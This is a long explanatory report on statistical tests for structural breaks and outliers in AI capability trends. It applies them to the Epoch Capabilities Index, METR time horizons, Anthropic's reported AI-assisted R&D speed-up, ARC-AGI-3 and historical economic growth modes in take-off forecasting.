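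To decide how many breaks there are, the forecaster can test no breaks against one, then one against two, and so on. In many models the forecaster can also find the breaks one at a time, because the first search finds whichever real break improves the fit most. But Casini and Perron report that this result doesn't hold for breaks in a straight-line trend, which is the usual case with AI scores. A forecaster who suspects two changes of slope should therefore estimate both dates together.

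As a series gets longer, the error in the estimated date of a change becomes a smaller share of the series' length, but the error counted in observations does not shrink to zero.

A forecaster who accepts a break must still choose which data to forecast from. Hansen says that there is "no good theory" of forecasting when a series has breaks, and suggests using only the data after the estimated break date. In the invented series, this gives a forecast of 42 for year 13, with a 95 per cent range of 36.1 to 47.9. If the forecaster assumes that only the level changed and estimates a common slope from all twelve scores, the forecast is still 42 but the range narrows to 39.6 to 44.4, because the old scores help to estimate the slope. If the slope also changed, the old scores are the wrong data for estimating it, and the second range is too narrow.

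### Watching for a change as scores arrive

The tests so far look back over a finished series, whereas a forecaster following AI receives new scores all the time and could repeat the tests after each one. Repeating an ordinary 5 per cent test would eventually produce a false alarm even if nothing had changed. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method for continuous monitoring. One simple version is

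S = the larger of 0 and (previous S + z − 0.5)

where z is the distance of the new score above the old trend, measured in standard errors. The null hypothesis is that the old trend continues, and the forecaster raises an alarm when S exceeds 4. If the trend and the noise are known, this gives a false alarm about once in 340 scores.

CUSUM is good at finding small, lasting changes. If every new score is 1.5 standard errors above trend, none is significant at the 5 per cent level by itself, but S grows by 1 each time and the alarm comes with the fifth. In the invented series, the ninth score alone takes S to 4.2. The first alarm doesn't show whether the cause is an outlier or a lasting change, but the later path of S does. S will tend to fall by half a unit a year if later scores return to the old line, and will keep climbing if they stay high.

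This version relies on knowing the old trend well. A line fitted to eight scores is already uncertain, and by year 18 its standard error is 2.1 units, twice the size of the noise. If the line is off, the forecaster would add up errors in the same direction and might raise a false alarm. Econometricians reduce this problem by refitting the line as new scores arrive. Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues (2002) describe *strucchange*, a free software package with both CUSUM-type tests and searches over Chow tests.

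### Comparing one line with two

A forecaster may also want to compare several descriptions of the data without making one of them the null hypothesis. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rewards a close fit and charges for each extra number that the forecaster has to estimate:

BIC = n × ln(SSE ÷ n) + p × ln(n)

where p is the number of estimated coefficients. A lower value is better. For the invented series, with the break fixed after year 8, the values are:

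| Description | BIC after nine scores | BIC after twelve scores |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 14.7 | 19.1 |
| One line and a single outlier | 2.9 | 19.5 |
| Level shift | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Slope change | 2.9 | 16.9 |

After nine scores, the three alternatives to one line are exactly tied. After twelve, they are far apart, and a single outlier becomes the worst of the four descriptions. A difference of d between two descriptions corresponds roughly to odds of e^(d/2) to 1, so the level shift is almost 2,000 times better supported than the slope change, though twelve scores are too few to take that number literally.

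The forecaster also chose the break date from the data, so the date should count as another estimated number. With twelve scores, this adds 2.5 to the level shift's BIC and doesn't change the ranking. It could change the ranking if the evidence were weaker, and a forecaster who forgets to count the date will find too many breaks. The BIC also ranks only the descriptions on the list. If the real series is a smooth curve, two straight lines will often beat one, even though nothing changed at any particular date.

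### How false alarms arise

If someone checks twenty independent series at the 5 per cent level and none of them has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A simple remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of checks, which gives a cut-off of 0.25 per cent for each. The ninth score in the invented series has a p-value of 0.32 per cent. That is well below the 5 per cent cut-off for a single test, but above the 0.25 per cent cut-off that applies if the forecaster noticed the score because it was the most striking of twenty.

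In an example from economics, Hansen tested whether his growth model had broken down in its last three years. He applied two versions of the end-of-sample test to forecasts over eight horizons. One of the sixteen p-values was 0.02, and fourteen were 0.18 or higher. He concluded that there was no evidence of a breakdown. Someone who saw only the 0.02 would have concluded the opposite.

AI scores are often records, which violates the tests' assumption that errors around a trend are roughly independent. Each record has to beat the last one, and a lucky result stays on the graph until another model exceeds it. If the scores of 100 models differ only by chance, the models will set about five records, most of them early, and the graph will seem to show rapid progress followed by a slowdown. Records also depend on the number of models. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.5 standard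 deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is 2.5 above. If a field starts releasing ten times as many models, its yearly record can therefore jump even if the typical model has not improved.

Errors can also persist because each system builds on the last. In a random walk with drift, the score rises each year by an average amount plus noise, and each year's noise carries over into all later scores. If the invented series works like this, the latest yearly gain of 7.1 should be compared with the seven earlier gains, which average 2.0. The p-value is then 1.5 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. The forecast also changes. The expected score for year 10 is 36, the same as after a level shift, even though no structural break has occurred. Econometricians call this kind of series a unit root process. In his review *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) lists tests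 that distinguish it from a broken trend as one of three major innovations in the subject. These tests need far more than nine scores to work well.

### How the scale can create or remove a break

A series that grows by a constant percentage curves upward on an ordinary scale, so a forecaster who fits straight lines to it will eventually find a break even though its growth rate has not changed. On a logarithmic scale, the same series is a straight line. A series that rises by a constant amount is straight on an ordinary scale but appears to slow down on a logarithmic one.

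The choice is difficult even for the invented series. A straight line fits the first eight scores only slightly better than an exponential curve, with SSEs of 6.0 and 6.5. If the forecaster takes logarithms and repeats the prediction test, the expected ninth score is 30.0, t is 1.7 and the p-value is 13 per cent. A score of 34 lies inside the 95 per cent range of 25.1 to 35.8, so the forecaster no longer rejects the old trend.

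A logarithmic scale can be reasonable for the length of task an AI system can complete, if that length tends to double. For a percentage score on a test, neither a linear nor a logarithmic scale is obviously right, because the score cannot exceed 100 and must eventually level off. It is safest to choose the scale before seeing a surprising score, because a forecaster who chooses it afterwards can often conclude either that the trend has changed or that it hasn't.

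### How often the tests miss a real change

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change. In the invented series, the prediction test at the 5 per cent level has only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting a true jump of 3 units, or a year and a half of progress, and roughly a one in four chance of detecting a jump of 2 units. A result of no significant change is therefore weak evidence that the trend has stayed the same.

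Slope changes are harder to detect than jumps because a forecaster needs several scores to measure the new slope. Suppose there are eight scores before a break, the date is known, the noise is the same as before, and the level may also have changed. The approximate power at the 5 per cent level is:

| Scores after the break | Slope rises from 2 to 3 | Slope rises from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 65% |
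| 4 | 45% | 95% |
| 5 | 70% | above 99% |
| 6 | 90% | above 99% |

With yearly scores, a forecaster would need about six years to be fairly sure of noticing that progress had sped up by 50 per cent. The wait is longer if the date of the change is unknown, because the test then has a higher cut-off. More frequent scores help, but ten scores from closely related models contain less information than ten independent ones.

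Low power also makes the changes that a forecaster detects look too large on average, because only unusually large estimates pass the test. A forecaster who reports a statistically significant doubling of the rate after three scores should expect the real increase to be smaller.

### Detecting an acceleration in simulated AI scores

Researchers can measure power and false alarms directly by simulating data in which they know whether the trend changed. Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind did this for AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They had developed a statistical method that combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) into one estimate of each model's ability, and they wanted to know how soon it would detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

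The researchers simulated models whose ability rose steadily until a chosen date and then rose two, four or eight times as fast. One set-up had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, and each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers added noise, discarded scores too close to 0 or 100 per cent, and used their method to estimate each model's ability from the remaining scores. They then fitted two connected trends to the best models, choosing the break date to fit the data, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope was more than a certain multiple of the first.

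This procedure detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when noise was moderate and all the models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 per cent faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

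This speed came with a high rate of false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress without acceleration, the procedure reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average, and in 14 to 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They call the detection method "ad hoc" and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations for further study. On real scores, the ratio of the slopes was just below their threshold of two.

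Such an alarm does little to prove that progress has accelerated. If a forecaster initially gives acceleration a 10 per cent chance, and the procedure never misses a real acceleration, then by Bayes' rule an alarm raises the probability to 23 per cent when the false alarm rate is 38 per cent. Even with the lowest false alarm rate, 14 per cent, the probability rises only to 44 per cent.

One likely cause of the false alarms is that the procedure compares two slopes without checking how uncertain they are. In the first eight scores of the invented series, where nothing changed, lines fitted separately before and after the end of year 3 have slopes of 1.1 and 1.8, so noise alone makes progress look about 60 per cent faster. A test like Andrews's sets a cut-off that allows for this noise and for the search over dates. It would give fewer false alarms but would probably take longer than two or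 three months to detect a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues suggest that statistical methods for testing data as they arrive might improve this trade-off between false alarms and delay.

### Looking for jolts

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) suggests that AI may improve in "jolts", periods when its acceleration is increasing. Acceleration is the second derivative of ability with respect to time, so during a jolt the third derivative is positive. To find one, Orban would smooth a series of scores, fit a curve, calculate its first three derivatives and test whether the third is reliably above zero.

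This definition does not separate jolts from ordinary exponential growth. If ability grows as e^(kt) with a positive k, its third derivative is k³ × e^(kt), which is always positive. Ability that grows as t³ also has a positive third derivative, although each doubling takes longer than the one before. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative is not enough to make doubling times shrink, but elsewhere in the paper he calls shrinking doubling times its direct consequence.

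He also defines a scale-free version that is more useful:

J = (third derivative × ability) ÷ (first derivative × second derivative)

J is 1/3 for growth as t³, 1 for exponential growth, and 3 for a hyperbolic curve such as 100 ÷ (100 − t), whose doubling times shrink. Comparing J with 1 would separate these three examples, but checking the sign of the third derivative would not, because it is positive in all of them. A simpler test is to plot the logarithm of ability and check whether the line bends upwards, which means that doubling times are shrinking.

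Third derivatives are also very sensitive to noise. A forecaster can estimate one from four consecutive yearly scores, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each score produces a standard deviation of about 4.5 in the estimate. The exponential curve through the first eight invented scores has a third derivative of only about 0.025 when the score is 20, so the noise in the estimate is nearly 180 times larger than the quantity being measured. Smoothing helps a lot if there are many scores, but it can create artificial bends, particularly at the end of the series.

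Orban tested his detector only on simulated data. It looks at the size, shape and duration of possible jolts, and he reports these results:

| Noise | Real jolts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

These error rates are much lower than those of Ho and colleagues, but the two sets of simulations are not comparable. Orban generated exponential, levelling-off and jolting curves, so his results show how well the detector recognises the kind of jolt he built into the data. They are not evidence that AI progress has jolted, and he says that tests on real data are still needed. He would like at least five years of scores from each benchmark, but as Ho and colleagues point out, models reach the top of most AI benchmarks within a few years or even months.

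## Whether AI measurements since 2024 show outliers or a new trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a long enough history for forecasters to try these tests on real AI systems. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, using the method of Ho and colleagues. The record ECI score has risen much faster since the spring of 2024 than in the year before. It is harder to say whether progress sped up again in 2026, when Anthropic announced a model far above the trend of its earlier models.

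### The bend in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change in the rate of progress across 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that had set a new record, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The lines fit best when they met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 per year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

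The BIC was 47.0 for this bent line and 50.4 for a single straight one. That corresponds to odds of about 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend, even after Epoch counted the date of the bend as an extra estimated parameter. The bent line also had the lower BIC in about 80 per cent of 2,000 random samples from the same data.

This is decent evidence, but the published figures imply that a single line explains about 94 per cent of the variation in the records, and that adding the bend raises this only to 96.5 per cent. They also imply an F statistic of about 10 for the change in slope. That would be significant at the 1 per cent level if Epoch had picked the date in advance, but when the date is found by searching the data, the large-sample threshold is 12.2. Epoch's 90 per cent ranges are also wide, running from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend and from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the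 speed-up.

The old rate of about 8 points a year also hides a very uneven history. These rates use only the first and last record in each period:

| Period | Change in the record | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 (Gopher to GPT-4) | 104.0 to 125.8 | 17 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 (GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo) | 125.8 to 127.3 | 1 |
| April 2024 to November 2025 (GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro) | 127.3 to 154.0 | 17 |

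The first rate is uncertain because Gopher's score could be anywhere from 82 to 110. Starting instead from GLaM, which came out five days later and scored 109, lowers the rate to 13. Still, the record seems to have climbed quickly until GPT-4 and then barely moved for a year. GPT-4 may have been an outlier like the *Great Eastern*, far enough ahead that other developers needed a year to pass it. In that case, the change in April 2024 was partly the end of a pause. Epoch found that leaving out models from before 2023 hardly changed its conclusions, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the slow year then makes up most of the "before" period.

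### Eight curves

A bent line is only one of the curves that can describe an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures. These were the ECI, the time horizon published by METR, and two measures that Epoch built itself, one from a group of maths benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and its time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

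In the formulas below, y is the score and t is time in years. For time horizons, y is the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

| Curve | Formula | What it means for progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | The rate never changes |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Two straight lines | Reasoning models can have their own level and rate |
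| Line with at most one bend | Straight on each side of a date | The rate may change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c × ln t) | Progress speeds up, but only slightly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | The rate keeps rising, faster for a larger p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | The rate grows by a constant percentage |
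| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch used the BIC only to decide whether and where the third curve should bend. It ranked all eight curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured the error in predicting the next six months, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the process. This method suits the question better than the BIC does, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

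Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them. The four versions used only record-setting models; the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; a daily series of the best score so far; and a daily series with straight lines drawn between the records. The straight lines keep a month with many releases from looking like faster progress.

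On three of the four measures, Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Overall, two separate trend lines described the data most accurately, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well. Epoch repeatedly removed a small part of the data and did not rule out any curve that beat the best one in at least 5 per cent of these trials. It concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. This is a serious gap for a take-off forecast, because a pair of straight lines and a hyperbola can predict the next six months equally well even though only the hyperbola goes to infinity.

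Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit them best. The test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused recent training on such tasks. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

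### Reasoning models as a reference class

A forecaster who draws one line with a bend assumes that all record-setting models belong to one class and that something changed for the whole class in April 2024, while one who draws two lines treats reasoning models as a separate class. The same new model can be an outlier under one approach and on trend under the other.

GPT-4.5, a model without built-in reasoning that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137.6. According to trend lines that Epoch AI published in September 2026, this was 2 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or about four months early, and 6 points below the line for reasoning models. GPT-4.5 doesn't appear on a graph of overall records because OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already scored about 143.

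In this newer analysis, the record rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for the others. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line was already 4.7 points above that of the other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. This was both a level shift and a slope change.

The scores of the non-reasoning models show that reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Their record rose by 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 to 126.5, and by 11.1 points in the following year, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The rate of 6 points a year is an average of a very slow year and a fast one, and the fast one began months before anybody released a reasoning model. Epoch also says the division is not clean, since developers began using more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them at around the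 same time.

The two-line description also benefited from hindsight. Epoch's forecasting exercise for the ECI starts in June 2024, when no reasoning models had come out, so nobody could have drawn a line through them. A forecaster at the time would have needed to recognise the new class from its first one or two models.

For new models, it no longer matters much whether one fits a separate line for reasoning models or a single line that bends in April 2024. Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the reasoning line is now the line for the best models. It rises by 14 points a year, close to the 15.5 that Epoch found after the bend.

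### Records in 2026

Epoch's line comes with a 90 per cent range for the next record at each date, so forecasters can check later models against that range. Epoch took its data on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Only the last two rows of this table test the line, because Epoch used the earlier models to fit it and they were bound to lie fairly close to it.

| Model | Score | Trend line | 90% range |
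|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 | 155.0 | 152.3–158.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157.2–164.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9–166.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 167 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 174 | about 168 | about 164–174 |

Astra's score, from Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), was less than 2 points above the line and well within the range. Fable 5.2's score was about 6 points above the line, or five months early, and at the top of the range. That score comes from Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a dashboard that plots Epoch's data.

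Only about one new record in twenty should be that high. But developers set seven records between October 2025 and June 2026, and at that rate even a steady trend would produce such a model about every two years. The comparison is also rough, because Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 122 on the dashboard and 126 in Epoch's September table, perhaps because of a recalculation or because the dashboard uses a different version of GPT-4. If the scale has shifted by a few points, Fable 5.2 could be well inside the range or clearly outside it.

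### Claude Mythos Preview

A similar question had come up in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, which reports the developer's tests of the model, Anthropic plotted its models on its own version of the ECI. On that graph, Claude Opus 4.6, from early February, scored about 153, and Mythos Preview, two months later, scored about 161. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months. By AI Impacts' formula, the discontinuity was about four months, while the smallest that AI Impacts counted in its survey was ten years.

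Anthropic fitted lines with a bend and found that the slope after the bend was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on where it put the bend. The highest ratio came from putting the bend at Opus 4.6, after which the slope was 67.4 points a year.

So wide a range is what one should expect when a single high score does most of the work. If a line has to bend upwards to reach one new point, then roughly

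new slope = old slope + points above the old line ÷ years since the bend

Suppose a model stands 6 points above a line that has been rising by 15.7 points a year:

| Bend placed before the new model | New slope | Ratio to the old slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 51.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 27.7 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 21.7 | 1.4 |

The same model can therefore support a claim that progress has more than tripled or that it has sped up by 40 per cent. Neither figure helps much in predicting the next model's result, which might fall on the old trend line.

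The obvious worry was that Anthropic's AI systems had begun to speed up their own development. Anthropic's system card estimated that AI had sped up the company's research overall by well under a factor of two. If that is right, AI assistance can't explain a fourfold increase in slope and probably can't fully explain a 1.86-fold increase. Model size is another possible cause, since leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of Anthropic models, larger than the Opus line. Moving up a tier gives a developer a one-time jump in capability, and getting another jump this way requires moving up again.

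Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which stayed near the old trend line (+1.0 points, compared with +5.8 for Mythos Preview). A forecaster who had switched to the new slope would have been badly wrong about Opus 4.7. But if Mythos Preview was the first of a larger kind of model, Opus 4.7 belongs to a different reference class, and the useful test would be the next model of Mythos Preview's size.

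Later system cards gave lower figures. Anthropic's September card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, slightly below the bottom of the original range. These estimates are much better than the 4.3 because they use several models after the change. The fall is also consistent with the first detectable sign of an acceleration tending to exaggerate it.

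### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers had spent about eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic staff and studying the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

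The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR put the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to the report quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card mainly because it includes newer, then-unreleased models, three of which Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

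Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. His reason is that they continue to climb above the old trend line. He accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump. His argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if outsiders could examine the unreleased models' scores.

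When METR added other companies' models to the data, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. If Anthropic was behind the leading companies in 2025, part of its rapid progress was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth for AI as a whole. If the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, their old scores were too high and 1.4 is too low.

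Epoch's public scores favour the idea that Anthropic was catching up. In late September 2025 its best public model scored 146.9, 3 points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. The rates below use only the scores at the start and end of each period:

| Period | Anthropic's best public model | Best public model from any company |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 points a year | 14.8 points a year |
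| September 2025 to June 2026 | 22.4 points a year | 18.0 points a year |
| Speed-up | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |

Two end points can't give a precise rate, and internal models may have moved further ahead of public ones in the meantime. But a forecaster who wants to know about the best AI systems in general should not simply use Anthropic's figure.

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the speed-up. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff at Anthropic were still using AI mostly as an assistant. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people had answered with little thought and faster employees do not speed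 up the whole company by the same amount.

METR also listed reasons why the 1.9 might be misleading. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, as the flat year after GPT-4 suggests. But the figure could prove too low if further automation of research speeds up progress again. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence.

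Readers can't resolve these disagreements because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public still has only METR's judgement, which covers only Anthropic.

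Even the full data might not show what kind of change this is. According to a commentary on METR's findings, reported by Globaia, the scores fit two explanations equally well: a one-time rise to a faster pace, and a feedback loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Only the feedback loop implies that the slope will change again.

### Time horizons, hacking tasks and revenue

METR's time horizons are lengths of time, a more natural unit than the ECI's, but their trend depends heavily on the starting date. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days from 2023 onward, or about sevenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* looks only at models from 2024 and 2025 and finds a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It also includes a scenario in which the doubling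 time returns to seven months by the end of 2026, and notes that the faster trend could come from METR's choice of tasks, because the tasks test only coding.

Epoch AI found that progress in this series also sped up, by 40 per cent from October 2024. The acceleration was smaller than the one in the ECI and came later in the same year.

The measurements reveal little about 2026, because the time horizons of the newest models are extremely uncertain. In Epoch's copy of METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 289 minutes, with a range from 109 to 1,225. The top of that range is eleven times the bottom, a difference of about fifteen months of progress at one doubling every 129 days. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend but within the margin of error, and about on trend when the required success rate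 was 80 per cent instead of 50. METR then ran out of long tasks. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tests, and the best models had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, so the measure became unreliable when forecasters needed it to judge Mythos Preview and its successors.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the latest models were above its earlier trend for hacking tasks. It said it was too early to call this a new trend, which seems right because so few models lie above the old one.

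Revenue is closer to Christiano's preferred measure of AI progress, and it also appears to accelerate. Todd gives the combined growth of the leading AI companies, without Google's Gemini, as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But he observes that OpenAI had basically been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total grows faster even if neither company does:

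growth of the total = OpenAI's share × OpenAI's growth + Anthropic's share × Anthropic's growth

If Anthropic's revenue grows 10-fold in a year and the other revenue grows 3.5-fold, the total grows about 4.2-fold when Anthropic starts the year with a tenth of the revenue, and about 6.8-fold when it starts with half. A search for structural breaks would probably find one in this total, even though neither growth rate changed. Something similar happens on the ECI when the record passes from slowly improving models to quickly improving ones, so it helps to look at each group of models separately before concluding that a trend has changed.

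### A leap on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In percentage points, this is one of the steepest rises on any AI test. But on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Astra was only about 5 points above Opus 5 and close to the trend.

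Part of the difference comes from averaging. The ECI combines more than fifty benchmarks, so a leap on one of them moves it very little. The rest comes from the shape of the scale. Researchers who build indexes of this kind usually assume that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a controls how sharply the chance rises. On this S-shaped curve, a model far below the difficulty of a test scores almost nothing however much it improves. When its ability approaches the difficulty, the same improvement adds tens of percentage points. The logarithm of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) removes this effect, because it rises in a straight line with ability. If one treats the ARC-AGI-3 scores as success rates, they become:

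| Model | Score | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up (September) | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, set-up with OpenAI's features (September) | 99.9% | 6.9 |

The models gained about one unit a month between March and July, and again between July and September. Three scores can't establish a trend, but on this scale they show no sudden jump. The largest difference in the table is between two results for Astra on the same day. The foundation ran it both in the standard set-up and with software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory, which raised its score by 6.4 units, more than the whole improvement since March. A forecaster who compared the 99.9 per cent with earlier results from the standard set-up would mistake a change in the test conditions for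 a jump in ability.

ARC-AGI-3 was also only a few months old, so developers had had little time to work on it. Christiano would expect large jumps on such a measure.

### Points without a natural unit

A more basic objection to all these comparisons of slopes is that nobody has shown that the step from 120 to 130 on the ECI is as large as the step from 160 to 170. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. These anchors set the zero and the size of a point, but they don't establish that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in capability.

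Suppose Epoch counted every point above 150 as half a point and adjusted its S-shaped curves to match. The ranking of the models and the predicted score of each model on each benchmark would stay the same. But the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra would shrink from about 17 points to 8.5, and progress would seem to have slowed sharply in the last year. A different adjustment could make progress seem to have accelerated sharply over the same period.

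Epoch AI is confident that the index follows a single underlying factor in AI progress, but finds the factor "a bit difficult" to interpret. Its best evidence for a real acceleration is that several measures sped up at around the same time, including METR's time horizon, which Epoch did not design. This evidence is only partial, because Epoch built its maths index with the same kind of S-shaped curve and the same fixed scores for two models, and a time horizon looks steady or explosive depending on whether one takes its logarithm. But Epoch found a straight line when it used a very similar method for WeirdML V2, so the method doesn't always create an acceleration.

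Some comparisons avoid the problem by using dates. o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model passed that score until GPT-4.5 did five and a half months later. Stretching the scale would not change this lead. It could change METR's estimate that Anthropic has nearly doubled its pace, because Anthropic's models covered the lower part of the scale at the old pace and the upper part at the new one.

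## How take-off forecasts use past cases

Forecasters who agree that AI progress has sped up can still disagree completely about take-off because they interpret the speed-up with different models. A surprising AI result may change an input to a forecast (such as the current level of ability), change a parameter (such as the growth rate), or show that the model is wrong. A new input often changes the forecast only slightly, while a new parameter or model can change it drastically.

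The oldest models of take-off come from economic history. World output grows far faster now than it did in the Stone Age, and forecasters can use past accelerations in growth as the reference class for an acceleration caused by AI.

### Hanson's growth modes

The growth figures that Yudkowsky objected to come from an attempt to describe the whole human economy with a few exponential curves. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world product, or global GDP, going back two million years. Most of them are really population estimates, since people lived close to subsistence until recently. He found that three growth modes fit the series well, and added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier mode:

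| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The economy actually doubles about every 15 years. The curve gives 6.3 because it treats the industrial revolution as a slow transition that was only half complete in 2020. Hanson joined each pair of modes with the formula

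combined output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, and a larger a makes the switch sharper. His estimate of a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and only 0.094 for industry, which helped farmers as well.

To forecast a fourth mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones:

next doubling time = 6.3 years ÷ speed-up

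The three speed-ups in the table give doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

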